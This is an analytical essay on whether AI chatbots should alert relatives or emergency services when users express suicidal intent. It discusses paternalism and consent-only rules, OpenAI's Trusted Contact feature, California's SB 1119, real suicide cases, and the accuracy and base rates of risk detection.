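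None of these studies was limited to suicidal people, and hospitalization is a much stronger intervention than a message to a relative. They also cannot include anyone who died before the second interview. At most, they show that a refusal during a crisis is often a poor guide to what the person will think later. They also show that a large minority, and in some samples perhaps a majority, never come to approve of the intervention.

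The treatment may also have produced the approval. A patient who still depends on her doctors may find it easier to agree with them, and one who hopes for an early discharge has a reason to say the admission was right. Months of being told she was ill may also have changed how she thinks about herself. Gardner and colleagues reduced the first two problems by interviewing people after discharge, but this did not reduce the third.

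A person's later approval of being overridden is most convincing if it lasts after treatment has ended and she is willing to sign a Ulysses contract authorizing the same intervention next time, because signing limits her own power to refuse. The next intervention would also satisfy the consent-only rule, since she would have consented in advance. Her approval is good evidence of what she wants, but it does not establish what a stranger in a first crisis would want.

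### Where soft paternalism stops

Suppose a woman with terminal cancer has told her doctor and her sister for months that she wants to die before the final stage. She now tells a chatbot that she intends to end her life tonight. A chatbot that knows nothing of those months has some reason to doubt her choice, since pain or untreated depression could be distorting her judgment. But once a competent person has talked to her and found her choice voluntary, a soft paternalist must stop interfering. Anyone who still tries to stop her is acting as a hard paternalist. Even the check may harm her if she has only a few clear-headed days left, because it uses up some of that time.

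Hunger strikes are a hard case for a rule based on imminence. A prisoner who refuses food usually wants a concession, not death, and for weeks anyone can ask her whether she means to continue. Under the World Medical Association's Declaration of Malta, force-feeding a competent striker is never acceptable. Near the end, starvation may leave her too confused to decide. A rule based only on how close death is would then allow doctors to reverse a decision they had respected for weeks. A soft paternalist would follow the refusal she made while she could still decide, just as the Ontario court upheld Georgette Malette's card refusing blood.

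A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood does not want to die, so her refusal is not self-harm in the usual sense. But her death can be as imminent and irreversible as in a suicide attempt, so an argument for intervention based only on those facts would apply to her too. Her case differs in two ways. A long-held religious commitment gives no particular reason to doubt that her choice is voluntary. A transfusion also cannot be undone, whereas a man pulled back from a bridge can return to it. An intervention is temporary in Feinberg's sense only if the person can still carry out her original choice afterward.

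The boundary between soft and hard paternalism is easy to blur in practice. Pope, who defends some forms of hard paternalism, argues that Feinberg stretched the definition of soft paternalism to cover interference that is really hard paternalism. The sliding threshold could allow this, because if irreversible choices must be almost fully voluntary, almost nobody who is in pain, frightened or grieving will qualify. A soft paternalist could then stop almost every suicide indefinitely and still claim to be interfering only with involuntary choices.

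### Is it circular to treat a wish to die as incapacity?

Critics also charge that a finding of incapacity can be circular. A supporter of intervention may say that a suicidal man's refusal does not count because he lacks capacity, then cite his wish to die as proof. If she accepts no other evidence, he can never prove her wrong, and the finding merely restates her disapproval of his choice. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act rules out this reasoning because it does not allow a person to be treated as lacking capacity merely for making an unwise decision.

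Statistics about mental illness do not entirely solve the problem. Doctors use recurrent thoughts of death as a standard symptom in diagnosing major depression, so a high rate of depression among suicidal people partly reflects the definition. The other symptoms, such as loss of sleep and energy, are evidence of depression that does not depend on the wish to die. Even so, many depressed people can make decisions, including about their own treatment.

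Appealing to the person's own values can be circular in the same way. *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes judging someone by an outside standard from judging him by a standard within his own outlook, which includes his "true" or "ideal" self. A supporter can fairly point out that a man's plan conflicts with promises he made last week. But if she assumes that his true self must want to live, she is judging him by an outside standard.

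The better answer to the charge is that suicidal intent is a reason to check but never settles what the check will find. Suppose that 80 of every 100 people who announce an imminent plan would no longer want to die the next day. Nobody can tell in advance which 80 they are, so there is a case for delaying all 100 by a day. After that day, the figures give no reason to keep overriding the people who still want to die, because the 80 have already changed their minds.

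The check also has to be one that a suicidal person could pass. An assessor could ask whether he is drunk or psychotic, whether he understands what would happen, whether his reasons are based on a false belief, and how long he has wanted to die. Jurisdictions such as Oregon, which allow terminally ill adults to get help to die after doctors have assessed them, accept that someone can want to die and still be able to make that decision.

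This answer removes the circularity only if the intervention is brief and ends with a real assessment. Even then, people whose choice was voluntary lose a day and perhaps their privacy. A chatbot company that only alerts a relative has begun to interfere without arranging the assessment that was supposed to justify the interference.

### A therapy assistant that may do either

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) illustrates an attempt to write such a conflict into rules. It proposes GRACE, an architecture that separates an AI system's moral reasoning from its pursuit of its goals. A moral module works out which kinds of action are permissible, a decision-making module chooses among them, and a guard blocks anything else. An outside adviser, who could be a person or a committee, corrects the rules when the system behaves badly.

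The paper's main example is an imaginary therapy assistant, though the paper stresses that this does not endorse hasty use of AI in therapy. The assistant starts with two rules: protect private information, and follow the patient's explicit wishes. The second outranks the first. A depressed patient then writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. He has expressed no wish about intervention, so only the privacy rule applies. That rule forbids the assistant from revealing where he is, so it does nothing.

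The adviser objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The moral module adds this as a third rule and ranks it above privacy only, because no other existing rule applied in the case. If the patient sends the same message again, the assistant must report it.

In the next scenario, the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene, so all three rules apply. Reporting the danger conflicts with both privacy and the patient's wish. The rules for reporting danger and respecting the patient's wish both outrank privacy, but the system does not rank them against each other. The moral module therefore permits the assistant either to report the danger or to respect the patient's wish.

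The decision-making module then chooses, and may consider how real the risk is, whether an intervention is likely to work, and which option better serves its goal of providing therapy. In the example it decides to call for help, and the guard checks that it is dialing an emergency number. But the guard would also have allowed it to respect the patient's wish. The part of the system whose reasoning is hardest to inspect therefore chooses between overriding the patient and obeying him, although Jahn and colleagues designed GRACE to make such decisions open to challenge.

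The gap also depends on the order in which the cases arrived. If the patient's first message had included his request, both the privacy rule and the wish rule would have applied. If the adviser had made the same objection, the system would have ranked reporting above both rules and would have had to override the patient. An adviser could still correct this after the second message, but until then the patient's treatment depends on which message came first.

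Ranking the patient's wish above reporting would give the consent-only result in this case. The reverse ranking would lead to reporting in more cases than the imminent-harm exception would, because the reporting rule requires only that harm be foreseeable. Neither ranking reproduces Feinberg's view, which depends on whether the wish is voluntary. To follow him, the designers would have to suspend the wish rule while there is real doubt that the wish is voluntary, and restore it once someone has checked. They would also have to add a test of voluntariness and a time limit, which the example lacks.

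## Whom a consent-only rule leaves without help

A therapy assistant that followed the consent-only rule would tell nobody about the depressed patient going to the park unless he had authorized an alert beforehand. The obvious objection is that the rule abandons him. How serious that objection is depends on why he didn't authorize an alert. He may have decided against one, or he may never have heard that he could have one.

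"Abandons" is also a little strong, since the rule still lets the assistant keep talking to him and urge him to get help.

### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg was a 29-year-old public health policy analyst with no history of mental illness. In the autumn of 2024, after a summer of travel, she developed anxiety and sleeplessness. She saw a therapist and also used a prompt from Reddit to make ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* reports that her ChatGPT log ran to nearly 1,800 pages, much of it about recipes and job applications.

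Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, described the rest in The New York Times' *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025). Around early November, Rottenberg told ChatGPT that she planned to kill herself after Thanksgiving but didn't want to, because of what it would do to her family. ChatGPT urged her to contact someone right away. At other times it recommended professional help and a list of emergency contacts. She told it that she was hiding her suicidal thoughts from her therapist and did not plan to tell anyone. She died by suicide in February 2025, and her family found the conversations in July.

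Reiley asked whether the company should have programmed the chatbot to report the danger to someone who could have intervened. She wrote that a human therapist might have encouraged inpatient treatment or had her daughter committed. She also asked whether a chatbot could require a user to complete a safety plan before it gave any more advice. That would be much milder than an alert because the chatbot would tell nobody else, but a user could avoid it by closing the app.

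The case cannot show that an alert would have saved Rottenberg. Reiley wrote that "we can't know" whether commitment would have done so, and an alert does much less. Reiley also said, in an interview with Hepburn for *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter's ChatGPT Log*, that her daughter called her parents from West Virginia on December 14 and told them she had considered taking her life. They drove there to fetch her, and she convinced them that the danger had passed. OpenAI's Trusted Contact message leaves out the details of the chat, so it would have given them less information than she did. It might still have helped in November, when they knew nothing, or in January, if it had made them doubt her reassurances.

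Even the imminent-harm exception would probably not have allowed an alert in early November, because the date she gave was weeks away and there was time to persuade her. The exception might have applied when she asked ChatGPT for help with a suicide note, but neither Reiley nor NPR says when she asked.

The case also doesn't show whether Rottenberg would have told ChatGPT anything if she had known that it could alert someone. Reiley suspects that her daughter held back from her therapist for fear of being committed, and she told Hepburn that many people confide in chatbots because a chatbot can't report them. If so, a well-known alert system might have kept Rottenberg from writing the messages that would have triggered it. But Reiley also told NPR that without the chatbot, her daughter would probably have confided more in the people around her and might be alive. In that case, an alert system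 could have helped Rottenberg by discouraging her from confiding in ChatGPT, even if it never sent an alert. One death is not enough evidence to decide between these possibilities, and people who told a chatbot the same things and recovered rarely make the news.

### People nobody asked

Rottenberg could not have authorized an alert, because OpenAI launched Trusted Contact fifteen months after she died. Users can now authorize one if they know the feature exists. In September 2026, NPR tested how they would find out. Its reporter, a ChatGPT user, had never seen the feature mentioned, and neither had her editor or several other users she asked. A producer who had never used ChatGPT then created an account, and ChatGPT did not mention the feature during setup or when the conversation began. When the producer asked about it, ChatGPT suggested that she might be thinking of another app, and it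 did not confirm that the feature existed until the reporter insisted.

This was a single new account, and the producer seems to have used the voice version, where Trusted Contact is not yet available. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to a user who is typing and shows suicidal thoughts and significant distress. Some users will therefore hear of it, but apparently only once they are already in trouble.

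OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers, so nobody outside the company can tell what share of the users in danger the scheme covers. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, wants research on the scheme's effects before she believes that it saves lives.

Psychiatric advance directives give some idea of how few people may sign up. In the American survey that Scholten and colleagues reviewed, at least half of the patients wanted a directive but had not written one. Naming a contact takes much less work than writing a directive, which should raise the share of people who do it. But those patients already knew they had a psychiatric illness, and most chatbot users have no such reason to prepare for a crisis.

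The complaint that a consent-only rule abandons people is most convincing for patients like these. The rule is supposed to let people's own wishes govern what happens to them, but it fails to do that for someone who would have agreed to an alert if asked.

### People who did not expect a crisis

Suppose ChatGPT offers the feature to a cheerful man who has never been suicidal, and he declines because he sees no use for it. A year later he is planning to end his life. The company has his "no" on file, but he said only that he didn't expect to need help, not that he wouldn't want it if he became suicidal.

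Better wording could avoid much of this problem. A company could ask users, "If you ever seemed to be in danger of suicide, would you want us to tell someone?" instead of offering them a feature. That would be as direct as English law requires advance refusals to be, and a user who answered no would have refused the help itself. The company could also ask again every year, since people's lives change.

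People in a first episode of illness are harder to reach. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside ran focus groups this year with people who had lived with suicidal thoughts, and they told her they would like to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. They know what a crisis is like, whereas someone in Rottenberg's position has to prepare for a state of mind she has never been in. Most of the people who died in the Minnesota study died at their first known attempt. A scheme that appeals mainly to people who have already been through a crisis would miss many people like them.

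Under Szasz's weaker default, a patient could wait until after a first episode to forbid treatment, but the consent-only rule requires her to give permission before she has any experience to go on. This is less of a burden than it sounds, because she doesn't have to predict an illness. People list an emergency contact at a doctor's office, as NPR points out, and few of them expect an emergency there.

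Waiting until a crisis to ask works less well. Whiteside tried setting up Trusted Contact and found the steps simple, but thought they might have been harder to follow if she had been very upset. The contact also has to accept first, so a suggestion made during a crisis may come too late to help.

### People who believe they are a burden

Lockman told NPR that people who are seriously thinking about suicide often believe they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. She expects those who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts to be more reluctant to sign up when a chatbot suggests it. A woman who believes she is a burden may refuse to name her sister as a contact to avoid troubling her, although her sister would much rather get a frightening message than lose her.

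Like the man on Mill's damaged bridge, she is acting on a false belief that she might give up if she knew the truth. This is a good reason to doubt that her refusal is voluntary. But a chatbot has never met the sister, and another user who says that his family would be angry or would not care may be right.

A consent-only rule still allows a chatbot to challenge a person's belief that they can't confide in anyone. After reading Rottenberg's log, Whiteside told NPR that ChatGPT should have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist. It could have told her that many people who think they can't confide in anyone later find somebody they trust, and it could have helped her work out what to say. It didn't need her permission to do any of this. Some cases in which the rule seems to leave a person without help may therefore be the result of a poor conversation.

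Persuasion will not work on everyone. Lockman is not sure that a bot can help someone overcome the inner barriers to reaching out. Under a consent-only rule, the best chance of helping the people a bot can't persuade is to have asked for their consent before they came to see themselves as a burden.

### People with no one to name

Trusted Contact doesn't help a widower who has lost touch with his friends. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, warned in NPR's August report that a chosen contact who doesn't accept the invitation could add to the user's stress. Lockman adds that a mental-health professional is trained to help someone choose a contact, and that a chatbot can't replicate this.

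An emergency exception that let a company alert relatives would not help the widower either. The exception would have to allow a call to emergency services, which is a much stronger override. A consent-only scheme could offer him something milder by letting him name a crisis line instead of a friend and authorize it to call him. Wilcox would like chatbot companies to work with services such as 988, perhaps by having a trained person join the conversation. If the user can decline to talk to that person, and nobody else learns what he wrote, this comes close to an ordinary offer of help.

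Wilcox also points out that a user can avoid an alert by opening a second account with no contact. This is a weakness in the scheme, but someone who does this on purpose has not been abandoned, because he knew he could have an alert and took steps to avoid it.

### Ways of asking everyone

Wilcox thinks it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users while they are not in an emergency. A company could do this in several ways, some of which are incompatible with the consent-only rule.

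| Design | If the user does nothing | Does an alert rest on explicit permission? |
|---|---|---|
| An option in the settings | No alert | Yes |
| A question at sign-up that users can skip | No alert | Yes |
| A required yes-or-no answer | The user cannot continue until she answers | Yes, if "no" is as easy as "yes" |
| Enrolment by default, with an opt-out | The company may send an alert | No |

Adding a question at sign-up is the smallest change, but it reaches only new users. OpenAI would also have to ask its hundreds of millions of existing users. Many would skip the question, and the company would still not know what they want.

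Requiring an answer solves that problem, but someone who opened the app to find a recipe may not welcome a question about suicide, and may press whichever button makes it go away. An answer given that carelessly is weak as either permission or refusal. The company could reduce careless answers by asking a few days after sign-up, and by showing users their answer now and then so that they can correct it. It must also let people use the chatbot whatever they answer, because otherwise those who say yes may be agreeing only to get access.

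Enrolling everyone by default would probably protect the most people, but it gives up explicit authorization, as Apple's default for older watch owners does. A notice that users are certain to see, with a button to refuse, would make their silence better evidence of consent, but people often dismiss notices without reading them.

This design also has a practical problem, since a company can't alert a contact whom nobody has named. It would have to pick someone from the user's phone or messages, who might be the person she most fears, or send its alerts to the emergency services. A contact picked this way wouldn't have consented either. Anyone who favours this design has accepted an emergency exception that people can opt out of, and should defend it as one.

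Requiring companies to ask everyone, in clear words, whether they want alerts would therefore address much of the complaint without giving up the rule. Most of the capable adults left without an alert would then be people who had said they didn't want one. Some of them would die without an alert they might later have been grateful for, and a supporter of the rule has to accept that.

### Children and others who cannot authorize anything

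Better wording doesn't help a person who can't understand the question. A woman with a severe intellectual disability may never be able to authorize an alert, and a man with advanced dementia can't unless he arranged it before his decline. Read strictly, the consent-only rule forbids ever overriding them for their own protection. A supporter of the rule could let a guardian authorize the alert, but that is not permission from the person concerned, and the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities objects to guardians deciding for people in this way. The incapacity exception handles these cases much better.

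Parents usually give permission for their children. *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for California legislators, explains that after the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI, the company announced a way for parents to link their accounts to a teenager's and be notified when its system detects acute distress. Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

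California's legislators named Adam's Law, or SB 1119, after him. It covers companion chatbots, which the state defines broadly enough to include general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. OpenAI publicly supported the bill, as the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reported. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, and CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) lists it as Chapter 190 of that year's statutes. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of its requirements apply only from July 1, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*.

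The press release from the legislators who wrote the bill says that it includes "provisions requiring notice to a parent" when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is weaker. If a company determines that there is a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both. A company that connects the child to a crisis line can therefore comply without telling the parents. It must tell them, where practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations.

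An earlier draft, from June 2026, would have gone further. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it called for notifying a linked parent within 12 hours by default if the child's account showed a substantial risk of harm, even if the harm was not imminent or self-inflicted.

When a company notifies a parent under the final law, it must also tell the child, and it must have told children with linked accounts beforehand that this might happen. The child can't refuse, but at least knows who will hear about the conversation. The company may not use parental notice to meet its duty if the notice would risk serious harm to the child. This is a sensible protection for a teenager with a violent father, though the company may have to recognise the danger from the chat alone.

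A company that does not determine its users' ages must apply the children's protections to all of them. This does not override adults' choices, because they can decide whether to contact a crisis line, and the duty to notify parents concerns children's accounts.

The law also leaves a gap much like the one in Trusted Contact. A company can notify only a parent who has linked an account, so a teenager whose parents have never heard of the option gets only the crisis line. To narrow this gap, the law requires companies to promote parental controls.

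Linking the accounts may not be enough either. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* describes how the nonprofit Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI began rolling out in August 2026. Using more than a dozen test accounts, the nonprofit found that parents often received alerts late or not at all when a teenager's account discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked, and that much of the testing may have ended before then. Common Sense Media said some of its accounts had been linked long enough and still produced no timely alerts. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics.

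## Whether an AI can tell a real emergency

A user's permission to send an alert is of little use if the system fails to detect the danger, as Common Sense Media found with its teenage test accounts. Detection matters even more under an emergency exception, because the people harmed by mistakes never agreed to that risk.

A system that reads someone's messages may have to judge whether the person is expressing suicidal intent, whether an attempt is imminent, and whether the person lacks the capacity to decide. Any of these can be true without the others. A man who writes that he will end his life once his elderly mother has died has expressed intent, but the attempt may be ten years away. A woman who plans to end her life tonight may still have the capacity to decide. A delirious man may lack that capacity and have no wish to die. A chatbot only has to recognise intent to offer a helpline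 number. The imminent-harm exception also requires it to judge timing, and the incapacity exception requires it to judge capacity.

### Recognising suicidal intent

Current models recognise emergencies well when users are explicit. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, tested the detector behind Sona, a mental-health chatbot. After each conversation, a second model, Claude Opus 4.7, reads the transcript and decides whether to alert a clinician. It flagged all 58 test dialogues that four clinical experts had labelled as containing ongoing, active suicidal thoughts, and wrongly flagged 2 of the 309 they had labelled as showing no sign of a crisis. The comparison left out borderline dialogues, so it shows little about how the detector handles them.

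Some tests are weaker than their scores suggest. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) reports a perfect score for detecting imminent self-harm, but the test used only ten Reddit posts, from forums about suicide and depression, and there was no follow-up with the people who wrote them. The paper also misreads one of its results. The model raised no false alarms over the ten harmless posts but missed about three real crises, so only 77 percent of the posts it labelled "no crisis" belonged there. The paper treats that figure as a sign of a slight tendency toward false alarms.

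Many people hint at suicide instead of announcing it. *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, Hanson's article for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes a test in which a user mentioned wondering about death without saying how or when it would happen. The model treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reviewed four studies and found that chatbots broadly agreed with clinicians about very high and very low risk, but overestimated some risks in between and underestimated others. In one of the studies, GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran described to it, however mild the case. These studies used models from 2023 and 2024, which newer ones have since replaced.

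Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, tested newer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in July and August 2026. They wrote eight conversations in which the danger grew over five messages. In half of the conversations, it emerged through hints or contradictory statements. Experts set in advance the message by which the chatbot should direct the user to suitable outside help. In back-and-forth conversation, the chatbots met that deadline in 12 of 24 cases. When the researchers put all the user's messages into one prompt and asked the chatbots to consider them together, they did so in 21 of 24. The difference was largest for Doubao and absent for ChatGPT.

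The messages were the same in both versions, so a separate program that rereads them together might catch some emergencies that the chatbot misses. Sona works this way, but it checks the transcript only after the conversation ends, which could be too late for someone who has just said goodbye.

A detector also has to tell a present crisis from a past one. *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a collection of test cases labelled by clinicians, marks each crisis as ongoing or past for this reason. One Sona user who got a call from a clinician said in an interview that they had only been talking about their past.

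OpenAI has published more about how its models respond than about how accurately they detect danger. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that, in an automated evaluation, 91 percent of GPT-5's replies in deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm followed the company's guidelines. A good reply does not require the model to judge how soon someone might act, so the figure does not measure that ability. Even the clinicians who rated responses on mental health agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

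### Judging whether an attempt is imminent

In *K-Bench* (2026), Vowels, Vowels and colleagues tested 33 models, in 125 configurations, on 200 simulated conversations about suicide and other risks. The best models scored above 95 out of 100 for handling risk, and Claude Fable 5 ranked first. Weaker models often failed to ask what they needed to know, and scores for exploring a risk ranged from 22 to 93. Giving models more time to reason did not help on average.

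When clinicians rated the level of suicide risk in 151 transcripts, two clinicians chose the same level only 65.7 percent of the time. Most disagreements about severity were between neighbouring levels, particularly between high and imminent risk, the distinction on which an exception for imminent harm would depend. An automated judge matched the clinicians' consensus on suicide risk 77.5 percent of the time. But that consensus was based on the transcripts rather than on what happened afterwards, and Vowels and colleagues stress that their benchmark does not predict suicide attempts.

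The Sona study provides some evidence of what happens after real alerts. Over 30 days, 172 of 650 users triggered 284 alerts, 50 of them through conversation and the rest through a questionnaire. Clinicians began trying to contact people after an average of 11.5 minutes, but they reached only 73 of the 172. They completed 71 assessments, some with the same person. In 30 assessments they found no recent suicidal thoughts or past attempts, in 40 they found one or the other but no suicidal thoughts at that moment, and in one the person was having such thoughts. The questionnaire asked about the previous two weeks, so it was bound to pick up many people in no immediate danger. The people whom nobody reached may have been in more danger than those who answered.

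In the one acute case, the person described a concrete plan by text message and declined to make a safety plan. A clinician asked the county crisis service to check on the person, who denied any suicidal intent when the police arrived. The alarm may have been false, the danger may have passed, or the person may have been hiding their intent. A company that sends alerts often cannot easily learn from experience how accurate they are, because someone saved by an alert can look just like someone who was never in danger.

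Researchers can avoid that difficulty by predicting deaths from past records and then checking who died. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. In the studies that followed groups of people over time, the algorithms classed as high risk only 45 percent of those who died by suicide. About 6 percent of the people classed as high risk died that way. Spittal and colleagues concluded that the algorithms were no better than older questionnaires and too inaccurate for screening or deciding who should receive treatment.

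Most of these algorithms used medical records, whereas a chatbot may read a person's explicit plan for suicide. That could make the chatbot more accurate, but nobody has yet shown that it does. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that past attempts and self-harm are the strongest predictors of suicide, and most AI systems have no access to that history. They add that people can move toward a crisis and back within a single conversation.

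A rule about imminent harm also covers only a very short period, which makes the harm rarer and harder to predict. Spittal and colleagues report that 6.5 percent of patients leaving a psychiatric hospital harm themselves within a year, but only 2.1 percent do so within four weeks. The percentage for a single night would be lower still.

### Capacity has no good test

Apparently no one has published a test of whether an AI can tell from a conversation that a suicidal person lacks capacity. The closest study is *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (2026), by Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues. They gave three chatbots summaries of 234 cases in which Turkish courts had asked a medical board whether an adult needed a guardian. Gemini 3 Pro did best, matching the board's recommendation in 86.3 percent of cases. But a program that always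 recommended guardianship for mental illness or deficiency would have matched it in 65.8 percent.

The summaries also included the results of neurological and psychiatric examinations, which a chatbot would not have. The boards were judging whether people could manage their affairs over the long term, whereas an emergency exception depends on whether someone can make one immediate decision.

*Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, which compares models with physicians on 44 invented cases, includes one that is closer to an emergency. A 79-year-old man with chest pain refuses treatment, and the question is whether the ambulance crew should take him to hospital anyway. He is described as fully oriented, meaning he knows who he is, where he is and what day it is, but in practice a chatbot would have to find that out for itself.

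Signs of mental illness don't reliably show whether a person can understand a particular decision. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but someone with psychosis may still understand the decision, while someone who is very drunk may not, even without a mental illness.

In a proper test, a clinician would assess each person soon after the conversation for capacity to make the specific decision to refuse help. The test would have to include suicidal people who had capacity. Otherwise a model could get a perfect score by treating every suicidal user as incapable, which is the circular reasoning that English law rules out. Until someone runs such a test, a company has no measured error rate to rely on when it applies the incapacity exception to a user who is still writing coherent replies.

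### What rarity does to an accurate test

When a condition is rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. The share of alarms that are true, called the positive predictive value, depends on both how common the condition is and how good the detector is.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of weekly users, or 150 in every 100,000, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If Sona's detector checked all 100,000 and performed as well as it did in its test, it would flag all 150, but at its false-alarm rate of 2 in 309 it would also flag about 650 others. Fewer than one flag in five would be correct, even though the detector would have classified more than 99 percent of people correctly.

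Suicides are much rarer than expressions of suicidal intent. Glasner and colleagues report that more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, or slightly over 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide. The following calculation applies that rate to the 900 million weekly ChatGPT users that OpenAI reported in 2026.

| Quantity | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Users flagged each week | 1.35 million | The 0.15 percent estimate still holds, and OpenAI flags exactly these users |
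| Suicides among users each week | About 1,570 | Users die by suicide at the world average rate |
| Flags for each death | About 860 | OpenAI had flagged everyone who died |
| Alerts after human review | 13,500 | Reviewers keep 1 flag in 100 |
| Alerts about people who would die that week | About 1,260 | Reviewers keep 80 percent of the true cases |
| Share of alerts that are true | About 9 percent | All of the above |

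Some of these assumptions are generous. Many people who die by suicide will have told ChatGPT nothing, so OpenAI could not have flagged them all. ChatGPT's users may also differ from the world's population in age, health and country.

The assumption about reviewers is generous too. To get these results, reviewers would have to keep 80 percent of the true cases and only about 0.9 percent of the others, which makes them almost 90 times as likely to keep a true case as a false one. In the studies that Spittal and colleagues combined, the algorithms were about 7 to 10 times as likely to flag someone who went on to die or self-harm as someone who did not. If reviewers were 10 times as likely to keep a true case as a false one, and still kept 80 percent of the true cases, OpenAI would send about 109,000 alerts a week, and 1 in 87 would be true. People reading a user's own words might do better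 than an algorithm reading medical records, but they would have to do far better for 9 percent of the alerts to be true.

The calculation is also too strict in counting an alert as false unless the person would have died that week. Non-fatal attempts matter too, since they can cause lasting injury and may come before a death. If, for illustration, there were 20 non-fatal attempts for every death, and OpenAI had also flagged everyone who made one, about 1 flag in 41 would come before an attempt or a death. Reviewers who kept only 13,500 flags would then miss most of the people in danger, however well they chose.

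### How likely the danger must be

Whether 9 percent is good enough depends on what the alert does. Let p be the probability that an alarm is true, b the benefit of acting if it is true, and c the harm of acting if it is false. Acting then has an expected benefit of pb and an expected harm of (1 − p)c. It does more good than harm on average if

pb > (1 − p)c, or equivalently p > c/(b + c).

The benefit b is an average over all true alarms, including those where the alert comes too late or makes things worse. If acting on a true alarm does as much good as acting on a false one does harm, p must exceed one half. If it does nine times as much good, p need only exceed one tenth.

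Suppose messaging a friend over a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, and preventing a death is worth 1,000. If 1 in 50 messages sent in a real emergency prevents a death, b is 20 and the threshold is 1/21, or about 5 percent. A needless police visit can frighten or injure someone or lead to a hospital stay, so suppose it does 20 units of harm. If 1 in 10 visits made in a real emergency prevents a death, b is 100 and the threshold is 20/120, or about 17 percent. If 9 percent of alerts were true, the company should message the friend but not send the police. If only 1 in 87 were true, it should do neither.

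These numbers are invented, and changing them can change the answer. If preventing a death were worth 10,000 units, the thresholds would fall to about 0.5 and 2 percent, and the same 9 percent would justify both actions. The comparison between the two actions depends less on the exact values. If a police visit does 20 times as much harm as a message when the alarm is false, it requires stronger evidence unless it also does at least 20 times as much good when the alarm is true.

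Some people may not mind a false alarm. Several of the seven Sona users interviewed after triggering alerts were glad a clinician had called, even though they felt they did not need help. But they had consented to the study, and the call came from a professional, not from someone they knew. The formula also leaves out people who stop confiding in a chatbot because they heard about the alerts. And it compares acting with doing nothing, although the chatbot could keep talking to the user instead.

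### Whether a right can be one of the costs

A defender of the consent-only rule can reject this whole approach because the formula ignores who is entitled to make the decision. The company could add a penalty to c for violating a person's right to decide, but that would treat the right as one more harm to weigh, and a large enough benefit would still outweigh it. Dr. Shulman's blood transfusions would have passed the test easily, yet the court awarded Georgette Malette damages.

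The formula also adds together harms to some people and benefits to others. In the example with 9 percent true alerts, about 12,200 people a week would lose some privacy so that the company could try to save about 1,260 others. A supporter of alerts could argue that most users might accept the risk, since none of them knows in advance which group she will be in. That argument relies on hypothetical consent, and a company that can ask its users has little excuse for guessing what they would accept.

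The formula can still be useful if one accepts the objection. Where the right allows the company to override someone, the formula would determine whether doing so is worthwhile. For an unconscious driver who has recorded no refusal, the car's designers can weigh the likely benefits and harms. Users who have authorized alerts have accepted some false alarms, and a company could let them choose how sensitive the system should be.

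When someone refuses help, a soft paternalist must define p as the probability that the danger is real and the choice is not voluntary. If 9 percent of alerts were true and 80 percent of the people in those cases were not choosing voluntarily, p would be about 7 percent. The 80 percent is also invented, and without a good test of capacity or voluntariness, a company could only guess the real figure.

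### What state laws require

By the end of July 2026, 16 US states had passed laws on chatbots, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a technology commission of the Virginia legislature. Hanson counts nearly a dozen states that require operators of companion chatbots to detect talk of suicide or self-harm and connect the user to a crisis service such as 988. State attorneys general usually enforce these laws, and individuals can also sue in some states, including California and Oregon. None of the laws sets a specific threshold at which the operator must end a conversation.

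Several state bills require "evidence-based methods" of detection but don't make clear which methods qualify. Connecticut's SB 5 instead requires operators to use "clinical best practices and expertise" when they respond, which is hardly more precise. Oregon's SB 1546 also covers intent to self-harm, which an operator may have to infer from indirect signs.

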